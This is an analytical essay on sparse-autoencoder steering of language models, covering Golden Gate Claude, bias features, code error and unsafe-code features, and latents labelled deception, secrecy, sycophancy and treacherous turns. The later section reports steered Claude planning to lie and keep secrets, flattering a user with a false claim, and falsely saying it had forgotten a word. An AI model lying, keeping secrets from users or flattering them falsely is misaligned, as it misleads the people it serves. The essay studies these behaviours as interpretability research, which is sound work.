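Anthropic released the steered model to the public for 24 hours in May 2024, later in the same week that the report was published. According to *Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic's page introducing the demonstration, the model mentioned the bridge in reply to most questions, even when the bridge wasn't relevant. Asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day.

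Readers of printed steering examples can't see the prompts on which steering failed. The demonstration partly solved this problem by letting anyone try their own prompts, so users could see that the effect wasn't limited to a few well-chosen questions. But Anthropic had chosen both the latent and the steering strength, so the demonstration was not evidence that steering would work as well with a typical latent.

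Anthropic contrasted the method with instructions to play a part and with further training, and called it "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations. The change is precise in that it affects one direction at one layer, but its effects on the answers were broad, and the bridge turned up in conversations about almost everything. The demonstration was meant to have broad effects, but practical uses of steering, such as reducing prejudice in a model's answers, need the effects to be narrow as well as the change.

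### Testing steering on social biases

Five months later, Anthropic published a more systematic test, *Evaluating feature steering* (2024). Researchers selected 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social biases and political views. They steered the model with each feature at factors between −20 and 20, and gave it multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, medical knowledge, social bias and political opinion.

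Steering factors between −5 and 5 did little damage to the model's general knowledge, and this range was about the same for all 29 features. Accuracy dropped sharply outside it. If these factors are in the same units as those in the original report, the bridge feature, at 10 times its maximum, was well outside that range. The bridge feature wasn't one of the 29, so its effect on accuracy is unknown, but the demonstration could be entertaining even if the model became worse at answering exam questions.

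Within the safe range, the labels predicted some effects and missed others:

| Steered feature | What changed | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers | +50% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-immigration answers | +21.6% |
| Feature specifically about immigration | Anti-immigration answers | 3.9% |
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias score | +10% |
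| Gender bias awareness | Age bias score | +13% |

The anti-abortion result matches the feature's label. But the same feature affected answers about immigration far more than the immigration feature did, even though it doesn't appear to be active in texts on that subject. The gender bias awareness feature changed the age bias score even more than the gender bias score.

A feature's label also doesn't show which way its effect will go. Turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias increased the bias score, though one might expect it to reduce bias. An example in the original report had already suggested this effect. When the model was steered with this feature and asked to complete a sentence about a nurse, it replied that the sentence typically continues with "she" or "her". The feature responds to discussions of gender bias, which contain many stereotypes, so turning it up may simply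 activate stereotypes in the model.

Anthropic concluded that there is a disconnect between the contexts that activate a feature and the behaviour it produces. But steering with a feature for multiple perspectives and balance reduced bias scores in all nine categories of one test without lowering accuracy on it. The study covered only 29 features, a tiny share of the dictionary, and the results were noisy because the researchers estimated the model's answers from only ten samples per question. They also steered while the model was reading the question, so some effects may come from misreading it. Even so, a few unexpected effects are enough to show that researchers need to test what a feature does even when it has a label.

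### Latents that respond and latents that steer

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) investigated why labels based on activating text are so unreliable. They distinguished between what a latent detects in the input and what it promotes in the output, and built a score for each.

Both scores start by multiplying the latent's direction by the model's output weights, as Bricken and colleagues had done in 2023, and keeping the 20 tokens that it promotes most. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are in this list. For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly amplified the latent. They then looked at the best-ranked token from the list:

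$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{normal}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

Here $p$ is the token's probability, $r$ its rank among all possible next tokens and $|V|$ the model's vocabulary size. The score is high if amplifying the latent makes the model likely to produce a word that the latent is supposed to promote.

They scored 100 random latents from every layer of two of Google's Gemma 2 models. High input scores were common in the first half of the layers and high output scores in the last third, but few latents scored high on both. One latent that responds to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Steering with it had no useful effect at moderate strength, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". A latent that promotes the word "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output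 score of 0.81. When steered with it, the model wrote fluently about a girl whose hair was a mess.

The bridge latent is from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and it both responds to the bridge and makes the model talk about it. In the Gemma models, latents from the middle layers tended to have low scores for both behaviors. The bridge latent might be unusual, but the scores could also be a poor measure for such latents. The scores rely on matching individual tokens, so they may underrate a latent for an abstract concept that the model can express in many words.

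Arad and colleagues then used the output score to choose latents for AxBench, a 2025 benchmark that had found sparse autoencoders to be relatively ineffective for steering. The benchmark rates steered answers from 0 to 2, and these are the results for two layers of a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, as reported by AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
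| Latents, tested by Arad and colleagues without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt, as reported by AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper describes the improvement as two- to threefold, which is roughly right compared with AxBench's figures. But the paper's own results without a filter were already better than AxBench's. Adding the filter multiplied those unfiltered scores by about 1.9 at one layer and only 1.2 at the other, so something else in the set-up must account for the rest of the improvement. Choosing latents by their effects clearly helps, but asking the model to include the concept still worked about twice as well.

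Whether sparse autoencoders steer models better than simpler methods isn't settled. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which follows the steering procedure of Templeton and colleagues, argues that they can. Even if they do, good results from carefully selected latents don't mean that a latent's label predicts its effect. The output score of Arad and colleagues works because it tests the effect directly.

### More than one strength and more than one latent

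A steering example usually shows one latent at one strength, such as the Golden Gate Bridge latent at 10 times its maximum activation. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue that showing a single setting can hide important effects. They varied both the strength and the number of latents, working mainly with Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba.

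One latent had the label "AI self-disclaimer" because its top examples were statements in which a model says that it is only an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. At a steering strength of 500, about a third of the typical length of the activation vector, the model began to sound like a contemplative philosopher. At 1,000, the disclaimers had disappeared completely, although the label suggests that turning up the latent should produce more of them.

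Only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent, so on this model the change of voice is hard to separate from the damage done by strong steering. There was a clearer case on Gemma 2 2B, where suppressing a similar latent replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we". A search of the 50 top-ranked latents on Qwen found no more coherent cases, because the answers had already deteriorated at the strengths where the style changed. Such switches do occur, but it isn't clear how often.

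Their results for groups of latents are more striking. They chose three latents, labelled as philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder about the cosmos. When they suppressed any one of these, the model could still write a recipe or explain how to change a tyre. When they suppressed all three, some of these answers were still grammatical but had placeholder words instead of content. The labels give no indication that writing a recipe depends on these latents.

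Any large enough change might damage a model, so the paper compared suppressing the three latents with distorting the activation vector by the same amount in random directions. A strict test for placeholder text flagged 7 of 72 answers with the three latents suppressed, but only 6 of 2,400 with random directions. The damage therefore depends on which directions are changed, as well as on how much. The result also suggests that tests of single latents can be misleading because the other latents may compensate when only one is missing.

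Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also found that common quality checks can miss a decline in a steered model's output. Many researchers judge whether the model is still coherent by looking for endless repetition or answers of abnormal length. In some of the pair's tests, these checks found no failures even though the variety of words had fallen to a third of its normal level. Earlier studies that relied on such checks may have overestimated how strongly a model can be steered before its output degrades.

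*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tests whether the side effects of steering a latent can be predicted beforehand from statistics that are easy to collect, such as the latent's direction, the distribution of its activations and which other latents tend to be active with it. The predictions cover whether steering has a consistent effect in different contexts and how much it disturbs other latents. They are somewhat accurate, but the statistics that predict side effects differ between models and dictionaries, so researchers would still need to run steering tests on each new dictionary before relying on them.

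## The code error feature

The code error feature is a latent in the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary that activates on many kinds of programming mistakes. Templeton and colleagues present it as a more sophisticated example than the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Code errors don't share a name or look alike, so a latent that responds to all of them would have to reflect some understanding of what the code does. The team looked in programming contexts because these allow precise statements about, for instance, whether code is correct. Running a program can show whether it works, whereas people may disagree about whether a paragraph concerns neuroscience.

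### From a misspelt variable to a label

The team started with a short Python function that has a bug:

```
def add(left, right):
    return left + rihgt
```

There is no variable called `rihgt`, so calling this function causes an error. One latent was active almost continuously from the misspelt name onwards. It could have been responding to that name for several reasons, and the team tried to rule out some of them.

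| Text | Latent | What the result ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| The same misspelling in two other languages, C and Scheme | Active | A latent for Python only |
| "turn rihgt" in a request for directions in English | Inactive | A latent for any misspelling |
| Division by zero; a function told to print a message −1 times | Active | A latent for misspellings in code |

This was a good approach because each result could have contradicted the label the team eventually chose. The result for C and Scheme is also unusual, since the team's other Python latents generalized somewhat to related languages such as Java but not to more distant ones such as Haskell. The code error feature was the only concrete example they had found of an abstract code feature that spans many languages.

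They then looked through passages on which the latent was active, including array overflows, false assertions such as 1==2, text where a number belonged, attempts to write to an invalid memory address, and programs that exited with an error code. The team concluded that the latent represents a broad variety of errors in code. In a footnote, they add that they haven't shown it covers all errors, and they suspect there are many features for different kinds of errors. This is more likely given the dictionary's size, since a larger one might split the latent, as happened with the San Francisco latent.

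The web version of Templeton and colleagues' report shows eight of the latent's top examples, and most of the errors in them are deliberate. The examples include functions named `thisFunctionCrashes` and `hahahaICrash`, and an attempt to load `notAValidPythonModule`. Another contains `exit 1`, which is the normal way for a script to signal failure, not a mistake.

These examples suggest a different label, "code that is about to produce an error message". The tests in the table don't rule this out, because all their code appears in command-line sessions, where an error message could naturally come next. Python would print nothing after the call with −1, but the model may still have expected an error message. A better test would be an `add` function that subtracts. It gives the wrong answer without an error message, so a latent for bugs should be active on it and a latent for upcoming error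 messages should not.

The most important missing test is a count of how often the latent is active on a fixed set of correct and buggy programs. The team doesn't even give specificity scores like those for the bridge feature, noting that more abstract features are harder to assess quantitatively. That is true of most abstract features, but they chose programming because correctness is clear there. They could have run a few hundred programs to see which ones failed, then done the count for each group. Without this count, nobody knows how many bugs the latent misses or how often it is active on correct code.

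### Inventing, ignoring and repairing an error

All these tests concern what the latent responds to, so the team also steered the model with it to test its effect on the output. They gave the model a correct version of the `add` function and fixed the latent at 3 times its maximum activation. The model invented an error message saying that Python cannot add one integer to another.

They then restored the bug and fixed the latent at −5 times its maximum. Without steering, the model correctly predicted an error message, but with steering it gave the answer the function would have returned without the bug. When they also added a prompt for a new line of code at the end, the steered model rewrote the function with the correct variable name.

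The team calls the last result "somewhat delicate", since it depends on the details of the prompt, but argues that it points to a deep connection between the latent and the model's understanding of bugs. It is the most interesting of the three results because the alternative label doesn't explain it as easily. A latent that promotes error messages would produce one when turned up and prevent one when turned down, but it is less obvious why turning it down would repair the code. This result is also the least stable of the three, and the team doesn't report how many prompts they tried.

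The negative value makes the results harder to interpret, since a latent's activation can't normally fall below zero. As with the bridge feature, the team reports no result for setting the latent to zero. They also report no comparison with an unrelated latent at the same strengths. Changing an unrelated latent probably wouldn't make the model invent an error message, but it might well disrupt the model's prediction of one.

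### The unsafe code feature and search by classifier

Templeton and colleagues found another code feature by a more systematic method. They took a small set of secure and vulnerable programs, recorded the activations of the latents on each one, and trained a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. A linear classifier multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} w_i f_i$$

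Here $f_i$ is the activation of latent $i$, and training sets the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$ so that vulnerable programs get high scores and secure ones get low scores. Latents with large weights are then candidates for closer inspection. This search led to the unsafe code feature, which is active on security vulnerabilities. The team mentions no other use of the method.

A classifier makes the search less dependent on one prompt, but it can also pick latents by luck. Suppose there are ten vulnerable and ten secure programs, and that a coin toss decides whether each latent is active on each program (both assumptions are invented). The chance that a given latent is active on all the vulnerable programs and none of the secure ones is:

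$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}$$

The smallest dictionary has 1,048,576 latents, so on average one would separate the programs perfectly by chance. Researchers therefore need to test the chosen latent on new programs. The 2024 report gives neither the size of the set nor the classifier's accuracy.

It does give other evidence that the choice wasn't luck. The latent is also active on general discussions of security vulnerabilities and on pictures of people bypassing security measures, although the classifier learned only from code. When the latent was set to 5 times its maximum, the model wrote a C program that reserved one byte too few for a piece of text, so copying the text overran the reserved memory. The program also didn't free the memory afterwards. Without steering, the model made neither mistake.

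More recent work suggests that a single latent for unsafe code would capture only part of how a model represents security. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) trained linear classifiers on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to detect five types of vulnerability. The classifiers separated safe from vulnerable code with 71% to 87% accuracy. They worked best on a layer between 9 and 11 for four of the types and on the last layer for the fifth, so a dictionary trained on one middle layer, like the one for Claude 3 Sonnet, could miss part of this information.

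A model may also recognise unsafe code by what is missing from it. In *Dissecting the Black Box*, Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B to classify 236 vulnerable and 236 safe C and C++ functions. They found that the model relied mainly on components that respond to safe coding patterns and called a function vulnerable when these were inactive. They also found neurons that were more active on vulnerable code, so the two mechanisms can coexist. Searching only for latents that are active on vulnerable code would miss the mechanism that mattered more in this experiment.

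### The addition feature and functions that call other functions

The team doesn't say how they found the addition feature, but their tests of it are better controlled than their tests of the code error feature. The addition feature is active on the names of functions that add numbers. It was active on the name `bar` when `bar` added its two inputs, but not when `bar` multiplied them.

That could still mean that the latent responds to a nearby plus sign. The team therefore wrote two programs that both defined `foo` as addition and `goo` as multiplication. In one, `bar` called `foo`, and in the other it called `goo`. The latent was active on `bar` only when `bar` called `foo`. Both programs contained the same plus sign, so its presence can't explain the difference. The model has to connect `bar` with the function it calls to distinguish the two cases. The code error tests include no pair of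 programs this similar.

The latent also seems to affect the model's calculations. When the model had to work out the result of code containing an addition function, the latent was among the ten with the strongest attribution, an estimate of how much each latent contributed to the model's answer. The team then fixed the latent at 5 times its maximum while the model read a function that multiplies 1 by 2. The model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

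These results are convincing for a few short programs. They don't show how well the latent works on longer chains of functions or on addition without a plus sign, but the method would extend easily to both.

### Labelled tests of latents in open models

In 2025, researchers began using hundreds of labelled programs to look for code-correctness latents in open models, which is closer to the missing count. The most direct attempt is Tahimic and Cheng's *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). They had Gemma 2 2B attempt the 1,000 problems of MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises, and counted a program as correct only if it passed all of the problem's three tests. They used half of the problems to choose latents, a tenth to set thresholds and the rest for evaluation.

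To find a latent for incorrect programs, the pair searched the Gemma Scope dictionaries for all 26 layers. They excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of a general text sample, and chose the one with the highest value of:

$$t = \frac{\mu_{\text{incorrect}} - \mu_{\text{correct}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{incorrect}}^2/N_{\text{incorrect}} + \sigma_{\text{correct}}^2/N_{\text{correct}}}}$$

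Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the latent's non-zero activations in each group, and $N$ is the number of programs in that group. A high value means the latent is reliably more active for programs that turn out to be incorrect.

Tahimic and Cheng write that this latent predicts errors reliably, with an F1 score of 0.821. F1 combines specificity $P$ and sensitivity $R$ (as defined for the volcano example) in one number, $2PR/(P+R)$. But the model solved only 29.9% of the problems, so an alarm that flags every program would already score very well. If the pass rate was the same among the evaluation problems, the comparison is:

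| Alarm | Specificity | Sensitivity | F1 | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent for incorrect programs | 70.3% | 98.5% | 0.821 | About 98% |
| Flagging every program | 70.1% | 100% | 0.824 | 100% |

The latent flags nearly everything, so it would be useless as the alarm for developers that the paper suggests. Its activation does contain some information, since a random incorrect program gets a higher activation than a random correct one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A latent chosen for correct programs does about equally well on this measure, although its F1 is only 0.504. The difference between the two F1 scores probably comes from the low pass rate, although the paper concludes from it that the model represents errors better than correctness. The latent for correct programs does at least score slightly better than flagging every program as correct,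 which would give an F1 of 0.46.

Their steering results have a similar problem. They chose another latent for steering, and turning it up fixed 4.04% of the incorrect programs but broke 14.66% of the correct ones. At a pass rate of 29.9%, that means about 28 programs fixed and 44 broken per thousand. The paper acknowledges the damage and recommends steering only when an error seems likely, but that would require a much better error detector.

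In contrast to the Claude experiments, Tahimic and Cheng read the latents at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code, so there was no bug yet for a latent to respond to. They were testing whether a latent predicts that the model will fail. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) found that a linear classifier could predict correctness from the model's activity at the same position, even after accounting for the prompt's length. A single latent may capture too little of the information the classifier used.

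In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) compared buggy Java functions with their repaired versions, using GPT-2 small and Gemma 2B. They selected the latents whose activations differed most between the two versions, rather than looking for a single latent, and trained random forests (classifiers made up of many decision trees) on those activations.

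| Dataset | Buggy functions | F1 of the better model |
|---|---|---|
| Github-Bug Java | 90 | 0.89 |
| Defects4J | 488 | 0.76 |
| HumanEval | 162 | 0.67 |

Half of the functions in each dataset are buggy, so flagging all of them would give an F1 of 0.67, the same as the result for HumanEval. The 0.89 result is much better, but it comes from a test set of only about 36 functions. Performance also dropped when the researchers transferred a classifier between certain datasets, and they warn that the classifier may rely on superficial patterns.

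The illustrations of single latents are weaker evidence than the classifiers. One latent is active where a buggy function joins the parts of a web address, but the repaired function joins them too. The selection method may encourage such examples because it uses the absolute difference in activation, which can favour a latent that responds to whatever the programmer edited, whether or not the edit removed a bug.

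### Is there one signal for correctness?

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) looked for code correctness without relying on single latents. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, they compared the activity of four models on correct and incorrect programs and calculated a direction that separates the two. They then used the direction to pick the correct program out of four. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

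When the examples and test problems came from the same benchmark, one method picked correctly 71% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. The direction often worked much less well when they came from different sources. For Mistral 7B, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 36.3% when the examples came from another benchmark, and to 24.6% when they came from tasks written by a language model. A general signal for correctness should have depended less on the source of the examples.

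The team suspected that the directions were picking up irrelevant differences in style, so they made pairs of programs that differed only in a small bug, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. On one benchmark, directions based on these pairs very accurately separated the two programs in similar pairs, but they were no better at picking the correct program from the model's own attempts. This fits the 2024 footnote because it suggests that small bugs and failed solutions don't share one strong signal.

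*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the structure of the model's computation instead. For each line of code, the researchers mapped how the active units of Gemma 2 2B influenced one another and the output, then trained a classifier on properties of the map such as its size and density. The classifier predicted correctness better than simpler measures in Python, Java and C++. However, GPT-4o decided which lines were correct, so the result partly depends on another model's judgement. The signal also comes from the whole map rather than from a single latent for errors.

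None of this supports the broadest reading of the code error feature, that a single latent distinguishes correct programs from incorrect ones. But the later studies mostly use a different meaning of "incorrect". An undefined variable or a division by zero is visible in the code itself. One of the faulty programs that Ribeiro and colleagues discuss should add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list, but it uses the odd positions instead. It runs without an error message, and nobody could tell it was wrong without knowing the task. The Claude latent might be good at detecting visible errors and still miss most failures of this sort.

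A fairer test could use existing programs. Ribeiro and colleagues made their pairs by applying 20 types of small edit to correct programs and keeping the versions that failed their tests, which gave them more than 32,000 buggy programs. Some of these crash, and others run but return the wrong answer. Counting how often a candidate latent from an open dictionary is active on each kind, and on the correct originals, would show whether it responds to bugs in general or mainly to code that is about to crash.

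## The deception, secrecy and power-seeking features

Templeton and colleagues also searched the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries for latents that might matter for AI safety. They discuss a few at length, including ones for secrecy, manipulation and treacherous turns. An appendix lists 90 latents under headings such as "Power-seeking behavior" and "Deception and social manipulation".

The names of these latents are easier to misread than "Golden Gate Bridge". A deception latent could be active when the model reads about a liar, writes a story about one, or lies to a user. Most of the evidence from 2024 concerns reading, so the names are a poor guide to whether the latents could reveal the model's own lies.

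### Searching with sets of prompts

A single prompt was enough to find the bridge latent. One prompt works less well for an abstract theme, because the most active latents often respond to punctuation, syntax or particular words in the prompt. The team therefore used several prompts on a theme and kept only the latents that were active on all of them. They often added contrasting prompts without the theme and dropped every latent that was active on those. Sometimes the team had a Claude 3 model write the prompts, for instance by asking it for examples of "AIs pretending to be good".

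With $P$ for the theme prompts and $N$ for the contrasting ones, the filter keeps latent $i$ if:

$$f_i(p) > 0 \ \text{ for every } p \in P \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_i(n) = 0 \ \text{ for every } n \in N$$

The team typically read the activation $f_i$ at the last token of each prompt and used only a handful of prompts at a time. Here is an invented example with five latents, where the last two prompts are the contrasting ones:

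| Prompt | Full stops | Machines | Friendliness | Hidden motives | Suspense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot obeyed its makers and waited for its chance. | Active | Active | – | Active | Active |
| The computer acted friendly until the engineers left. | Active | Active | Active | Active | Active |
| The assistant praised the test it planned to cheat. | Active | Active | Active | Active | Active |
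| The robot obeyed its makers and watered the plants. | Active | Active | – | – | – |
| The computer was friendly and helped the engineers. | Active | Active | Active | – | – |

The contrasting prompts remove the latents for full stops and machines. The friendliness latent drops out because it is inactive on the opening prompt. Two latents remain, one related to deception and one to suspense. A researcher could remove the suspense latent with another contrasting prompt, such as "The engineers heard footsteps in the locked laboratory", but only after realising that suspense might be a problem.

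Luck matters less here than in the search for the unsafe code feature. If each prompt activated 300 random latents from the smallest dictionary, which is more than the actual average, the expected number active on all three theme prompts would be:

$$1{,}048{,}576 \times \left(\frac{300}{1{,}048{,}576}\right)^3 \approx 0.00002$$

Real latents aren't active at random, and some respond to a large share of all text, but the contrasting prompts remove most of those. The latents that remain almost certainly respond to something the theme prompts share, though it might not be the theme.

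Later work on reasoning suggests that this problem is common. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), Ma, Liang and colleagues examined latents that looked like reasoning latents because they were more active on text containing reasoning than on other text. The researchers inserted a few of the words associated with each latent into text without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the latents.

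Ma and colleagues offer an explanation based on the sparsity penalty. Reasoning takes many forms, but a few stable cues tend to accompany it, and a dictionary incurs a smaller penalty by representing the cues than by representing all the variation. Deception also takes many forms, and words like "secretly" and "pretend" often accompany descriptions of it. Their study doesn't cover deception or Claude, but the same word-insertion test would be easy to run on a deception latent.

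### Asking the model about itself

The team used the same method to study how Claude represents itself. They asked it four questions, such as "How do you feel?" and "What's going on in your head?", and looked for the latents that were most active across all four. They then dropped those that were also active when they asked about the weather. The report shows twelve of the remaining latents:

| Subject | What the latents respond to |
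|---|---|
| Machines | Robots with gendered pronouns; artificial beings such as cyborgs; AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity; statements that machines lack consciousness or emotions |
| Spirits, confinement and fiction | Ghosts, souls and angels; being trapped, for instance in a bottle; characters who realise that they are fictional |
| Conversation and work | Saying "I'm fine" insincerely; employees in service roles |
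| Grammar | First-person pronouns; reported speech; negation |

Templeton and colleagues conclude that the model's representation of its assistant character invokes common tropes about AI and is "heavily anthropomorphized". In summarizing the results, they mention robots, destructive AI, emotions, entrapment and ghosts, but leave out service work, reported speech and negation, which are also on the list and much less dramatic.

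The choice of questions explains some of the list. All four address the model as "you", and most are about feelings or thoughts. "How are you doing?" is also ordinary small talk, which probably accounts for the "I'm fine" latent. The weather question has none of these properties, so comparing against it can't filter out latents that respond to them. Putting the same four questions to a nurse in a novel would have been a better contrast, because any latent active for both the nurse and Claude could not be specific to Claude.

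Filtering out every latent that is active on the weather question also removes too much. Claude is still an assistant when it answers a question about the weather, so the filter drops any latent that represents this role in every conversation. The team had found a latent for dialogue and assistants that was especially consistent on prompts in Claude's chat format, and they speculate that it plays an important part in the assistant character. When they fixed it at −2 times its maximum and asked the model who it was, the model replied that it was a person who was there to help. The filter would presumably drop this latent too. The remaining latents reflect the difference between talking about oneself and talking about the weather, so they are bound to look stranger than the model's usual representation of itself.

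The team urges caution for a different reason. A latent for emotions might be active because the model is about to say it has none, and a latent for dangerous AI might help it explain that its training was meant to make it harmless. Neither would show that the model has feelings or malicious goals.

### Names and top examples

In writing about AI safety, a "treacherous turn" means that an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns against its makers once it is strong enough. The team gave this name to one of their latents, but none of the top examples they display for it is about AI:

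| Name in the main text | Subjects of the displayed top examples |
|---|---|
| Treacherous turns | A company that changes its behaviour once a takeover is complete; a platform that brings in adverts once it dominates its market; a prosecutor who breaks a promise after a confession |
| Biding time / hiding strength | Film dialogue about revenge, an army that isn't yet strong enough, and waiting for the right moment |
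| Influence / manipulation | Staying on a boss's radar; the way to a man's heart |
| Secrecy or discreetness | Covert military operations; donating under a pseudonym; secret court orders |
| Self-improving AI | Discussions of AI that can program or improve itself |

The name "treacherous turns" fits the pattern in the examples, since each is about somebody who cooperates until they have what they want. But it suggests a connection with AI takeover that the examples don't show. The appendix describes the same latent as "People exposing their true goals after a triggering event", which is less exciting and closer to the examples.

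Three of the five examples for "biding time" contain a form of the phrase "bide your time". The latent may respond to the idea of waiting for an opportunity or largely to this expression, and we can't tell which from the printed examples. The team could check by testing the latent on texts that describe a patient plan without using the phrase.

Claude wrote most of the labels in the appendix, and the team wrote the others by hand, without marking which are which. The headings above the labels also influence how a reader understands them. "Political revolution" and "Traps or surprise attacks" appear under power-seeking behavior. The list for deception and social manipulation includes one latent for text that expresses an opinion and another for expressions of empathy. "Situational awareness" in AI safety usually refers to a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, but the latents under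 that heading include one for suddenly feeling uneasy. These latents might still be useful for safety research, but their place in the list depends on an interpretation, and the report includes no test of it.

Anthropic connected the features to AI more directly in its public announcement, which lists power-seeking, manipulation and secrecy among the "potentially problematic AI behaviors" for which it had found features. Only the steering experiments could support this wording, because the features' top examples are mostly about people.

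### Making Claude keep a secret

For the secrecy latent, Templeton and colleagues set the activation to 5 times its maximum and gave the model a scratchpad, a space to write out its reasoning before it answers. In the scratchpad, the model planned to lie to the user and keep a secret. They give this as an example of a latent that does seem to cause the behaviour it is named after.

The example shows that the latent affects more than the words the model uses. But steering with the bridge latent had made Claude claim to be the bridge, and a model steered towards secrecy might write about secrets in the first person for the same reason. The team reports a single conversation. To find out whether the latent makes the model less honest, they would have to ask factual questions with known answers and count the false replies with and without steering.

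They made a similar case for a latent that responds to sycophantic praise, such as a courtier telling a lord that his wisdom is unquestionable. When a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses", Claude normally replied that the saying is old. With the latent set to 5 times its maximum activation, Claude called the user an unmatched genius. The steered answer is clearly false as well as flattering, so this example demonstrates an effect on honesty better than the scratchpad does, although it is also only one conversation.

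### The word that Claude claimed to forget

In the team's most interesting experiment on deception, they first asked Claude, without any steering, to forget a word. Claude claimed that it had, which was false because a language model can't forget a word that is still in the conversation.

The researchers looked at which latents were active just before Claude's final reply, rather than searching for one with "deception" in its label. They noticed a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they set it to twice its maximum before the reply, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't really forget information. Turning up another latent, for openness and honesty, also led to an accurate answer.

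The internal conflict latent is broad. Its top examples include a man in "a terrible quandary", and its neighbours in the dictionary concern tradeoffs, conflicting loyalties, guilt and legal disputes. Its label doesn't mention lying, so someone searching the labels for dishonesty would have missed it. Templeton and colleagues count it as an advantage of dictionaries that they could discover a relevant latent they wouldn't have thought to look for.

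That advantage is real, but the experiment leaves the latent's role unclear. If the model was in conflict between complying and telling the truth, raising the latent might have made the conflict harder to ignore. It might also have disrupted the reply in a way that many other latents could. The team doesn't report steering with unrelated latents or say how many candidates they tried. They also don't report whether any of the latents they had named after deception were active in this conversation. Claude had just made a false claim, so checking this would have been the most direct test of those names.

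Whether the false claim was a lie is debatable. The steered reply shows that the model had the information it needed to answer correctly. But people say "forget I mentioned it" without expecting anyone to actually forget, and the model may have been playing along.

### Seven comparisons with a simpler method

Researchers can also steer a model without a dictionary. They collect examples with and without a concept and subtract one group's average activation vector from the other's:

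$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\mathbf{x}(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n \in N}\mathbf{x}(n)$$

Adding a multiple of this steering vector to the model's activity should push its output towards the concept. Templeton and colleagues wanted to know whether their latents could do anything that this method, which takes much less compute, couldn't. They chose seven concepts for which they had found a latent using only one or two example texts and had steered successfully with it. In most cases they built the vector from those same texts, writing a contrasting text if they hadn't used one to find the latent. They then tuned the strength of each vector by hand.

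| Concept | Latent | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | Worked | Worked about as well |
| Agreement | Worked | Worked about as well |
| Secrecy | Worked | Failed |
| Sycophancy | Worked | Failed |
| Code errors | Worked | Failed |
| Self-improving AI | Worked | Failed |
| Making an illegal drug | Worked | Failed |

Because of how the team chose the concepts, the column for latents couldn't contain a failure. To see how much that matters, suppose that both methods work on half of all concepts, independently of each other. If researchers choose seven concepts on which latents worked, the probability that steering vectors work on two or fewer is:

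$$\frac{1 + 7 + 21}{2^7} = \frac{29}{128} \approx 0.23$$

So two equally good methods would produce a result at least this lopsided almost a quarter of the time. But some concepts must be easier to steer than others, so success with one method probably makes success with the other more likely. That would make five failures more surprising, so they probably indicate some advantage for latents. To measure the advantage, the team would also need to choose seven concepts on which steering vectors had worked and test the latents on those.

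Another limitation is that an average over one or two texts contains a lot that has nothing to do with the concept, whereas the dictionary learned its directions from a vast amount of text. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that with more examples, the simpler method might work as well as latents or better.

They also looked at the texts that activated each steering vector most strongly and couldn't interpret any of the vectors. This result is fairer in one respect, because they hadn't picked the seven concepts for having uninterpretable vectors. But they could already interpret the latents they chose, so it still doesn't compare a typical latent with a typical vector.

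### Seven matches out of 22

Researchers would like to know that a dictionary will contain a latent for any concept that is important for safety. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* distinguishes this from specificity. Even if one dictionary has a latent that is perfectly specific to deception, the next may not have one like it.

The post's author tried to check this with the appendix. Of its 90 latents, 22 are from the smallest dictionary, with about a million latents, and 68 are from the largest, with 34 million. The author looked for a related label in the larger dictionary's list for each of the 22. Seven had one and 15 didn't:

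| Label in the 1M dictionary | Match in the 34M list |
|---|---|
| Villainous plots to take over the world | Expressions of desire to seize power |
| Discussion of biological weapons / warfare | Biological weapons, viruses, and bioweapons |
| Seeming benign but being dangerous underneath | Descriptions of people fooling, tricking, or deceiving others |
| Betrayal, double-crossing, and friends turning on each other | None |
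| Spying or monitoring someone without their knowledge | None |
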